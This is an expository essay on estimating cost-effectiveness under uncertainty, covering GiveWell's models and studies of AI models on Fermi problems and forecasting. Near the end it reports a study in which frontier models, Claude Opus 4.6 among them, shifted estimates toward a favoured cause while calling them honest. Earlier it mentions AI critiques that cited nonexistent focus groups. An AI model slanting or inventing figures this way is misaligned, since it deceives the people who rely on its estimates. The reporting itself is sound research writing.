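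Multiplying means gives the mean of the product only if the factors are independent. If every pair of errors in the filter example had a correlation of 0.5, the true mean would be about 36 times the median, while the product of the means would still be 3.3 times the median. These large means depend on rare, extreme values, some of them impossible. For example, a lognormal distribution assigns some probability to more than 100% of people using a filter. Analysts who replace guesses with distributions therefore have to choose the shapes carefully.

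Multiplying the ends of the ranges is also misleading. If all nine factors in the Uganda model took their pessimistic values, the program would be about twice as good as cash. GiveWell's 25th percentile is higher, at 7 times as good, because all nine are unlikely to be that bad at once. To find such percentiles, analysts usually run a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor and multiplies them together, thousands of times.

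Dividing by an uncertain cost also needs care. Suppose a filter is equally likely to cost $10 or $40. With $1,000, the charity will hand out either 100 or 25 filters, an average of 62.5. Dividing $1,000 by the average cost of $25 gives only 40. Someone with a fixed budget should average the number of filters, while someone who has promised a fixed number of filters should average the cost. If a program might save no one, its average cost per life saved is infinite, because the cost per life is infinite in that case. Averaging lives saved per dollar avoids this problem.

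### The Drake equation

The best-known case of distributions overturning a conclusion concerns extraterrestrial life. The astronomer Frank Drake's equation estimates the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, the share of those that develop detectable technology, and the number of years a civilization remains detectable. Plausible best guesses often give a large number, yet astronomers have found no other civilizations, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

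Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from using single numbers for uncertain factors. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 with intelligent life. If the one-in-a-billion figure is treated as certain, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

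The average number of inhabited stars is 100 in both versions. With random factors, though, the median is only about 9, and a few very high draws pull the average up to 100. Using single numbers gave the right mean but a badly wrong probability that no stars are inhabited.

For the real equation, they used two sets of distributions. In the first, they picked each factor at random from values that earlier researchers had published, which gave a mean of 53 million civilizations but a 30% chance of fewer than one. In the second, they used their own judgment of the scientific uncertainty, which gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance of fewer than one.

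The second result depends heavily on one factor, the rate at which life begins. The paper gave this rate a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, and no one can check whether that spread is right. But moving the rate's middle value up by ten orders of magnitude hardly changed the result. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic published value still left a 41% chance of fewer than one civilization. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to claim to know much more about the origin of life than the paper assumes anyone does.

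"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates the chance that our galaxy contains no other civilizations, which depends on the low end of the distribution. A donor comparing charities usually wants the mean, which depends on the high end. If a charity evaluator has entered true means for independent factors, replacing them with distributions will show how uncertain its ranking by expected value is, but won't change the ranking.

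### Why the top estimate disappoints

An evaluator estimates many programs and funds those that look best, so the estimates for the funded programs tend to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that much.

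The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. But it weakens more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the wrong numbers to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time.

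More options and larger errors both strengthen the curse. If ten charities are equally good, and the estimate for each has the 0.67 spread of the filter example, the one with the highest estimate will typically look about 11 times better than it is. A holistic ranking is also subject to the curse. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst similarly observed that informal thinking about charities also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimization. Breaking the estimate into parts can weaken or strengthen the curse, depending on whether it reduces or increases the error.

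The standard remedy is to pull each estimate toward what is typical, and to pull harder on less reliable ones. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The typical value and the spread of true values around it form the *prior*, which is what one believes before seeing the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, with bell curves for both the true values and the errors:

adjusted estimate = estimate × T² / (T² + S²)

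Here the estimate is measured from the typical option, T is the spread of the true values, and S is the spread of the errors. If T is 0.4 and S is 0.67, the multiplier is 0.16 / 0.61 = 0.26. An option estimated at ten times the typical one is 1 order of magnitude above it. Multiplying by 0.26 reduces this to 0.26 orders of magnitude, so one should expect the option to be about 1.8 times as good as the typical one. The next table shows how much this result depends on T and S.

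| Spread of true values | Adjusted value of a "10 times" estimate, error spread 0.3 | Same, error spread 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.4 | 4.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.8 | 7.5 times | 3.9 times |

Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. If the true spread is 0.4, an option estimated at 4 times the typical one, with an error spread of 0.3, shrinks to 2.4 times. It then ranks above the less reliably estimated option, which shrinks from 10 times to 1.8.

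Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed a different remedy: ranking programs by a low percentile of their simulated results, such as the 20th. This penalizes uncertainty but doesn't account for how good options usually are, so the two remedies can favor different options. In this example, the 20th percentile is about 2.7 for the shaky option and 2.2 for the solid one, so Haber's rule would still rank the shaky one higher.

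GiveWell already reduces doubtful inputs, which is another reason it rejected the proposal. One trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because no one has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. Using a low percentile as well would count the same doubt twice. GiveWell also prefers to adjust the parts because its researchers find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a program's total cost-effectiveness is. This is the usual argument for decomposition, applied to the corrections instead of the estimates. GiveWell acknowledges that it cannot prove its method is more accurate.

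### Karnofsky's case against taking the numbers literally

GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had argued for such adjustments in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who rank charities by the output of a formula, however rough its inputs. He compared a restaurant whose 3 reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the second, although taking the averages literally favours the first.

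A beer-rating website handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each equal to the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Karnofsky wanted donors to adjust their estimates for charities in a similar way, but noted that charities have no obvious equivalent of the site's average. The prior for a deworming charity could come from deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and no one has the figures for any of them. He concluded that donors can rarely make the adjustment by formula and have to rely partly on intuition.

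He also applied the idea to extravagant claims. Suppose the value of an action typically lies within about 1 unit of zero, and someone claims that an action is worth X units. If the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. A donor should expect less from the larger claim because the error grows as fast as the claim. With a fixed error, a higher estimate always leads to a higher adjusted value, so an analyst has to consider how fast errors grow with the size of the claim.

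GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (Karnofsky, 2014) compares two ways of reasoning about a decision. *Sequence thinking* means putting everything into a single chain of best guesses and accepting the result. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting the influence of any very uncertain perspective.

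His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonize space. In the chain, the analyst halves the vaccination estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, and guesses about the value of the distant future can easily be that large. Cluster thinking gives an uncertain calculation no more weight when it favours one cause by a factor of 100,000 than when it favours that cause by a factor of 10.

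Karnofsky's main argument was that one badly wrong probability can make the whole product badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had justified signing up for cryonics with ten conditions, each 50% to 80% likely. If the true probability of one condition is 1 in 100,000, the product is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky added that forgotten conditions and inflated probabilities usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. He also argued that successful prediction systems in finance and politics combine several models and do not let an outlier dominate.

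That last point supports using several methods more than it supports his way of weighing them. The perspectives can share an error, for example if the experts based their opinion on the same calculation. Limiting the weight of extreme results will also mislead when one option really is thousands of times better. Karnofsky conceded a similar point, saying that he had at first resisted the claim that aid does far more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because it seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but later accepted it. Someone who weighs perspectives intuitively may also find it hard to explain the weights, so other people have little to check.

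Cluster thinking also differs from making a holistic estimate because it includes the calculation as one of its perspectives. It resembles MacGregor's advice to reconcile the results of more than one breakdown.

### What an explicit model is good for

Karnofsky still wanted GiveWell to build cost-effectiveness models. He thought they had probably helped more by making staff clarify and debate their views, and by raising new questions, than by ranking charities. On this view, a model can be worth building even if its final number is no more accurate than a guess.

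In 2023, GiveWell reviewed the inputs to its own model. To account for mosquitoes that resist insecticide, the model reduced the effect of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. That difference alone made nets look about twice as effective in Nigeria. The figures came from averages of very noisy laboratory tests, in which the share of mosquitoes killed ranged from 0% to 100% within many countries. GiveWell concluded that it might be sending too little money to Chad.

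It found a stranger figure in its models of vaccination programs. They implied that rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, was responsible for 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. Yet in an Indian trial, the rotavirus vaccine had cut severe stomach illness by 54%. Someone with only an overall impression of the two programs could not have found either problem, because they would have had no separate figures to check.

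A model also shows which facts are worth paying for. Before a recent grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell concentrated its research on how well nets work, how many children get malaria and die from it, and how long the nets last, because key numbers in the model depend on the answers. For a program that gives children preventive malaria drugs, GiveWell is paying for blood tests in Burkina Faso to find out whether families give the later doses at home.

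None of this corrects a model with the wrong structure, such as one that omits a benefit, and simulation doesn't either. GiveWell gave this limitation as a reason to consult experts and consider a charity's record as well.

### Audits, and the missing true answers

Outsiders and GiveWell's staff have both checked these models. Sam Nolan, Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao entered the contest with an analysis that put a distribution on every parameter of GiveWell's model. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, one of them explained that such distributions would allow explicit shrinkage of the final estimates. GiveWell's range for Uganda runs from 7 to 27 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. It covers only the middle half of the possibilities, so GiveWell's experts saw a 50% chance that the true value lay outside this roughly fourfold range.

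Correcting a single part may change the result by much less than that. In another contest entry listed by GiveWell, Isobel Phillips argued that better modelling of insecticide resistance could change the cost of saving a life with nets by up to 20%. Even a correction of that size can matter when a program is close to the funding threshold.

In 2022, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, found that its own method rated the same grants 18% more cost-effective than GiveWell's did. That is close agreement for two models of this kind, but organizations that use the same trials can make the same errors.

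GiveWell now also compares its forecasts with what happened, in reviews that it calls lookbacks. Its staff discussed four of them in June 2026, in the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*:

- GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families small sums to vaccinate their children, to prevent about 4,000 deaths. It now estimates about 8,000, mainly because the program cost half of the expected $40 per child.
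- It had expected about half of the people near a charity's chlorine dispensers to treat their water with them. Only about a sixth did.
- A net campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was about as cost-effective as forecast.
- Advice to Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia was hard to judge, because the government was already working toward the same goal.

If the benefit of chlorine is proportional to its use, the first three errors are −0.30, +0.48 and about 0 orders of magnitude. These are smaller than the filter example would suggest, but three grants are too few to establish a typical error. The lookbacks also miss some of the error. For New Incentives, GiveWell measured the program's cost and the number of children enrolled, but not the deaths prevented. The figures of 4,000 and 8,000 come from the same kind of model, the second with better inputs, so both include any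 error in the program's assumed effect on deaths.

The nets lookback came closer to checking an outcome. According to GiveWell's recap of *Looking Back to Give Better*, researchers compared children born at different times relative to local net campaigns, and the lookback estimated that the risk of child death fell by about 25%.

The chlorine case also shows that the data used to check an estimate can be biased. The charity's routine surveys had shown much higher chlorine use than independent surveys did. GiveWell's Julie Faller attributed the gap to three or four biases in how staff chose households and read the tests, which multiplied into a large error. GiveWell had granted the program about $65 million, and after the lookback it decided not to renew the funding.

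Most cost-effectiveness models can't be scored against a known true answer. No one can observe how many children would have died without a program, and GiveWell says it typically can't observe the true values of its parameters either. By contrast, researchers could score answers to the almanac questions in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments within minutes. The evidence on charity models consists of checks on some of the parts, comparisons with other models, and corrections that everyone agrees are improvements. None of the audits above compared a model with a holistic estimate by the same people, so they can't show whether multiplying the factors was more accurate than guessing the total. GiveWell could test this for costs and usage by recording its staff's direct guesses before they build a model, then comparing the guesses and the model's estimates with the lookback.

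### Models that AI builds or reviews

AI reduces the work of building and criticizing these models. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* describes how GiveWell asked AI models, from May to September 2025, to find weaknesses in its research on six kinds of program. The AI first summarized the academic literature. It then read GiveWell's reports, drafted 20 to 30 criticisms, and selected about 15 that seemed new and important. Staff spent about 75 minutes on each report, mostly reading the results.

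About 15% of the criticisms were useful. One was that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria deaths that GiveWell credits to nets. Another was that the cost-effectiveness model probably overstates the effect of programs for malnourished children, because staff weigh the children on admission, when they are at their worst, and some would gain weight without treatment. But the AI also cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. It made precise claims, such as a 15% to 25% loss of cost-effectiveness, without a solid basis, and it had trouble with GiveWell's large spreadsheets.

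ChatGPT 5 Pro was the best model GiveWell tried, though newer systems have since overtaken it. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of the AI criticisms were relevant. In August 2026, GiveWell reported that it had developed an AI model that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets under human supervision, which staff previously had to do through tedious checking. It still had less success with broader criticism. An outside developer argued in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* that the problem was asking one AI to do everything in a single pass, and built a six-stage system of several AI agents instead.

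The share of criticisms that staff find useful measures whether the AI helps them, not whether the revised estimates are more accurate.

QURI's Squiggle AI, announced in *Introducing Squiggle AI*, writes the whole model. It turns a question in ordinary language into a program that calculates with distributions, written in the Squiggle language. QURI suggests using it for early cost-effectiveness models and describes it as an experiment in how language models reason. It saves people the work of simulation, but the ranges it enters are still guesses, made by an AI instead of a person.

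Health economists build models to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. Many of these models are public, so researchers have measured a narrower kind of accuracy by asking an AI to rebuild one and comparing the results. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Economic Models*, a 2025 review, found five such studies, most of them using GPT-4, a model from 2023. The share of AI-built models without errors ranged from 60% to 97%. In one study, the error-free models reproduced the published cost-effectiveness ratios to within 1%.

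Researchers have begun to test other steps in the same way. *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*, by Ganna, Wang and colleagues, examines how accurately three language models find inputs in published research. *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?* tests OpenAI's o4-mini on 13 checks from the list that NICE, Britain's health-technology assessor, uses to look for mistakes in its models. All these tests compare the AI's answers with a published model, a published number or a known rule. An AI can match these perfectly and still reproduce a wrong assumption about how well the treatment works.

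## Tests of AI models on quantities

Researchers can check an AI model's estimates when the questions have known answers. Many of these tests use *Fermi problems*, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate by rough reasoning, such as the number of jelly beans that fill a bucket. People usually solve them by multiplying or dividing a few simpler quantities, in this case the volumes of the bucket and a bean, so these problems are well suited to testing whether decomposition helps.

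### Breakdowns with and without the facts

Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected 928 Fermi problems from websites, quizzes and science competitions. On their benchmark, realFP, a perfect answer scores 1, and each order of magnitude of error lowers the score by a third of a point, to a minimum of 0.

The researchers trained T5, a language model that predates today's chatbots, to answer either with a number or with a short program that broke the question into parts. A computer then ran the program. Some versions of the test also supplied facts. For a question about a school's weekly water use, these were the number of days in a week, the number of pupils, and the water each pupil uses in a day.

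| Facts supplied | Direct answer | Answer calculated from the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant ones | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Relevant ones among distractors, 20 in all | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Working by parts doubled the score when the model had the right facts, but did far worse than answering directly when it had none. Programs that failed to run scored 0, but this explains little of the result in the last row, since 83% of the programs ran. The direct answers were also poor, given that answering 1,000 to every question scores 0.22.

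The relevant facts supplied the values and also showed how to break down the question, since a model given three facts about a school only has to multiply them. When Kalyan and colleagues mixed in facts from similar questions, the model had to choose which ones to use, and most of the advantage disappeared.

Without facts, a model can choose the wrong parts or give them the wrong values. For the jelly beans, T5 correctly divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean. But its volume for the bucket was 134 times too small and its volume for the bean was four times too large, so it answered 10 instead of about 5,600. For the number of people in the air over Europe, it multiplied 10,000 people by 10 "stations". That breakdown makes no sense, but the result of 100,000 was close enough to the reference answer of 85,090 to score 0.98.

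Working in steps helps much more on school mathematics problems, which state every number the solver needs. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports that a language model got 33% of such problems right when it answered at once and 93% when it reasoned step by step. Planning subtasks and solving them separately did no better, at 91% to 92%, and used five to seven times as much text. These results are weak evidence about Fermi problems, where the model also has to supply the numbers.

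### Scores since 2021

In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on realFP without giving them any facts. GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.50 with the most detailed instructions and 0.47 with only the question. A score of 0.50 means an average error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, with errors above three orders counted as three.

Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a much larger test in 2026. They gave the 529 realFP questions with positive numerical answers to 15 models that anyone can download and run. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of the answers were correct to the order of magnitude, and 30% to 63% were wrong by more than a factor of 100. The most accurate model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose median error was a factor of nine.

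### Errors that all of a model's answers share

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers, with most models answering each question about 350 times. They could therefore separate a model's consistent mistakes from the variation between its answers. In orders of magnitude, they split the error of each answer into three terms:

error = overall bias + question error + residual

The overall bias is the model's average error across all questions. The question error is how much further off the model is, on average, on one particular question. The residual is whatever differs from one answer to the next. If A is the variance of the question errors and B is the average variance of the residuals, then averaging N independent answers gives an average squared error of

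bias² + A + B/N

Averaging more answers shrinks only the last term. For the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so averaging thirty answers removes only about 9% of the variance. If a model's guesses at the magazine's circulation scatter around 1.5 million and the true figure is 156,000, the average of thirty guesses will still be about ten times too high.

The researchers' main measure of accuracy was the average absolute error, counting errors above five orders of magnitude as five. On this measure, teams of thirty answers from the same model beat a single answer by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been unbiased on every question, the improvement would have been 74% to 79%. Once the researchers allowed for differences between questions and between runs, the residuals of two answers in the same team were almost uncorrelated. The answers agreed because they came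 from the same model and shared its mistakes about the question.

Part of the shared error is a pull toward a middle value, as in people. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the median point where overestimates gave way to underestimates was about 2 million. The slope b in the earlier formula was between 0.52 and 0.79. But this trend explained a median of only 17% of the variance in the question errors. Correcting the estimates with a straight line fitted to questions with known answers reduced the overall bias but left the question errors as large as before.

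Different models also made similar mistakes. After the researchers removed the effect of magnitude, the errors of two models on the same questions still had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7. The models may have learned from similar texts, or the questions may be misleading. The reference answers could also be wrong, so the researchers looked for questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the reference answer. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions, and removing these changed the results little. This check would miss a wrong reference answer if the models disagreed with each other.

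Discussion between copies of a model did not help much either. After two rounds in which each copy saw the others' answers and could revise its own, the typical spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the errors on the questions were almost unchanged. Teams of five improved on a single answer by 2.1%, but this took fifteen responses instead of one. Copies that revised their answers without seeing any others gained at least as much.

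Mixing five models of similar accuracy worked better, with 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of the models. But the mixture was not significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Anyone who knows which model that is may do just as well using it alone.

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, had reported much larger gains from combining guesses. They asked ten models how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a measuring cup, and took the median of 30 answers to each of 15 questions. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true number.

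| Estimator | Single answer | Median of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.8 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Taking the median helped the models that sometimes gave wildly wrong answers, because outliers have little effect on a median. GPT-4 rarely gave such answers, and the median barely improved its accuracy. GPT-4's error was 1.00, which is no better than answering zero every time. The median answer of a group of people had an error of 0.57.

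The two studies are compatible, since averaging helps when a model's answers vary a lot around roughly the right value. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used the same container questions, gpt-oss-20b was the exception among their models. Question errors made up only 0.19 of its variance, and a team of thirty reduced its error by 21.7%, compared with only 2.1% for the median model.

### Making the answer equal the product

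Averaging does not remove the question errors, so a better method has to change how the model reaches its answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this with several prompts, in teams drawn from five models.

Their baseline prompt already told the models to break the quantity into a short chain of factors and combine them, but to give the answer before the factors. The researchers had also switched off the "thinking" text that some models write before answering. A model that followed this format therefore gave its number before writing down any factors, which made the baseline closer to a holistic estimate than its wording suggests.

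In the calculator version, the models first listed their factors as bare numbers joined by multiplication and division signs, and software computed the result. This increased the error of teams of three by 0.54 orders of magnitude, multiplying it by about 3.5. The share of individual answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The table compares this version with the other prompts.

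| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Change in error (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Models list factors and a calculator combines them | Baseline | +0.54 |
| The same, with a list of reference values | Calculator version | +0.28 |
| The same, with a different system of units for each team member | Calculator version | +0.12, not significant |
| A different estimation method for each team member | Baseline | −0.10, not significant after correction |

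The researchers concluded that doing the arithmetic for a model does not help when the model has chosen the wrong factors, and that a product of several wrong factors "is less bounded than one wrong intuition". The scores support the second conclusion, since the spread of answers to a given question, including differences between the five models, rose from 2.0 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. If each product had four uncertain factors with unrelated errors, a spread of 3.3 would mean an error of about 1.6 orders of magnitude per factor, above the 1.0 that the break-even rule allows.

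It is less clear whether the choice of factors was the main problem. The scores do not separate badly chosen factors from sensible factors with bad values, and T5's jelly bean example shows that bad values alone can ruin an answer. The experiment also provides little evidence about arithmetic, because the baseline models answered before writing any factors to multiply. Researchers could test the arithmetic by having models multiply the factors they listed and checking the results with a calculator.

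The calculator version also removed a possible safeguard. A model that calculates the total itself can go back and change a factor if the total is absurd. Here the software's result was final, even if the model would not have given that number as a direct answer.

The reference values made the results worse, although accurate facts had helped T5. This is probably because the researchers chose them differently. Kalyan and colleagues supplied facts that fitted each question. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave every question the same list, which included the populations of the world and the United States, the density of steel, and the average weight of a person. A model can't get the number of jelly beans in a bucket from such a list, or learn from it which factors to use. The list may even lead a model to start from a constant that has little to do with the question, like the US population in the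 breakdown of Argentine immigration.

Giving team members different methods was the only change in the table that reduced error. One method was the baseline chain of factors, another worked backwards from the units of the answer, and a third had the model label each quantity as known, bounded or best avoided. In the other two, which were not really breakdowns, the model either set a lower and an upper limit and took the middle, or compared the target with a familiar quantity without being allowed to list factors.

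This mixture reduced error by 0.10 orders of magnitude, or 4.6%. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.022), but the researchers had tested six prompts, which made it more likely that one would look good by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.089). It also wasn't significant when they used the team's median answer instead of its average. Even if the gain is real, it may come from using varied methods or from comparison with a familiar quantity, not from breaking questions into parts.

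The researchers changed their prompt partway through the main study, and the results provide some evidence in favour of decomposition. The original prompt asked only for a best estimate and step-by-step reasoning. In July 2026, they replaced it with the baseline prompt, which told models to use a chain of factors and check the units. Six models answered the same questions with both prompts, and their average error was 0.20 orders of magnitude, or about 8%, lower with the new one. Excluding Mistral 7B, the two weakest of the six improved by almost 0.4 orders of magnitude, while the two 14-billion-parameter models barely improved.

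Both versions required the answer first, so this gain did not depend on writing out the factors beforehand. The new prompt differed in several ways, including a warning about dropping a factor of ten, and any of these differences might explain the improvement. Still, asking these models to think in factors seems to have helped a little, whereas forcing their answer to equal the product of the factors made it substantially less accurate.

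### Stronger models and longer reasoning

These results may not apply to the strongest current models. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them with fewer than 15 billion, and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A model that reasons at length before answering could try several breakdowns and discard any that give an impossible result. The researchers note that they did not test extended reasoning or looking up a value for each factor.

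*Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) tested a system that looked up values by searching Google for each intermediate question and passing the top result to a language model. Fermi problems remained "highly challenging" even when the researchers told the model which units to use. Current models search much better, so the result mainly shows that having a search engine does not guarantee useful values. Kalyan and colleagues' first condition is closer to what perfect retrieval might achieve, although it also showed the model which facts to use.

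*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models, including models trained to reason, on 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in any document, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers calculated the true values from databases of health records, company funding and job advertisements. They compared each model's estimates with averages of five random records.

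OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the true value than the average of five records for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of those on company funding and 37% of those on salaries. The models tended to guess too high. Changing the amount of reasoning, the instructions or the way of asking for an estimate made no important difference. But the standard prompt already asked for detailed reasoning, and no version required the model to estimate parts separately. The study therefore suggests that more reasoning alone may not improve an estimate, but it does not show whether breaking the estimate into parts would. The models it tested are more than a year old.

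Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with breakdowns when they tested frontier models in *Value Leakage*. They asked nine Fermi questions, such as how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. In some versions, the user mentioned a bet under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other versions swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would land on the "good" side half the time.

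Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that benefited the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one case, the cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million giraffe spots. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 450 spots on each of about 120,000 giraffes, or 54 million. While repeatedly describing its estimate as honest, it then lowered the number of spots per giraffe to 400, 350 and finally 300, and answered 36 million.

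The answer determined the breakdown, yet the breakdown looks like independent support for it. The same happens when people choose the last component to fit a total they have in mind. The change from 54 to 36 million is a factor of 1.5, which is too small to matter much on a benchmark that counts orders of magnitude, but in a cost-effectiveness model it could decide whether a charity gets funded.

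Most models showed less bias when their reasoning was longer, but Betley and colleagues warn against concluding that longer reasoning corrects bias. A model may stop reasoning once its estimate reaches the favoured side and continue if it hasn't, so the longest reasoning would tend to come from cases that started on the unfavoured side. The study also measured bias, not accuracy, so it can't show whether these models estimate more accurately when they break an estimate into parts.

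One safeguard, similar to the design of the calorie study, is to estimate each factor in a separate prompt that does not mention the total or what depends on it, then multiply the results outside the model. But this prevents the model from noticing an absurd total, as in the calculator test. A person or a second model with no stake in the answer could check the product afterwards and send back any factor that looks wrong.

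### Ranges that are too narrow

An analyst who builds a model from an AI's estimates also needs to know how uncertain each one is. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ranges on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. On average, ranges meant to contain the true answer 99% of the time did so 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly changed how often the ranges contained the answer. For GPT-4o mini, the 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time and the 99% ranges 64%.

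Newer models are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models on various reasoning tasks, found the most overconfidence on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest. The models that reason before answering gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

Breaking a question into parts does not correct ranges that are too narrow. Suppose errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each factor's 99% range contains the truth only 65% of the time. The real spread of the errors is then about 2.8 times what the ranges imply. If a Monte Carlo simulation multiplies four such factors and their errors are independent, its 99% range for the product will also contain the truth 65% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 but the simulation treats them as independent, its range will contain the truth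 only about 45% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges using a set of calibration questions with known answers. They measured how far the truth lay outside each range, found the distance that would have covered 99% of the answers, and widened every new range by that distance at both ends. The widened ranges contained the answer about 99% of the time. The correction depends on the new questions resembling the old ones, which is a reasonable assumption within one competition. That assumption is much less certain for the share of exotic-animal owners who would subscribe to a magazine, because an analyst may have no similar questions with known answers.

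## Tests of AI forecasters that use sub-questions

AI systems now forecast real events about as well as the best human forecasters, so a method that uses sub-questions has to improve on a strong baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots, scored so that zero means the two teams did equally well. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 0.26 by summer 2026, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places when people and bots competed as individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on a different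 benchmark. Most tests of sub-questions used older models, so a gain in those tests may not carry over to current systems.

### Sub-questions with their own research

The largest gain comes from the experiment by Bosse and colleagues. They randomly drew 500 of the 1,499 questions their AI system had written about events due between mid-October and the end of December 2025, such as whether a NATO country would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory. For each one, GPT-5 researched and forecast three to five sub-questions. Gemini 3 Pro then gave a final probability based on these and on GPT-5's research into the main question. For comparison, it also forecast each main question using only the research into that question.

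| Measure | Main question only | With sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

With sub-questions, the typical miss, measured as the square root of the Brier score, fell from 37.5 percentage points to 36.3, a modest but useful improvement. On the full set of questions, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster improved the Brier score by 0.015. The sub-questions improved it by a little more than half that amount.

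The gain could still be due to chance. When the researchers resampled the 500 questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant in their abstract, but the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard, even on a one-sided test.

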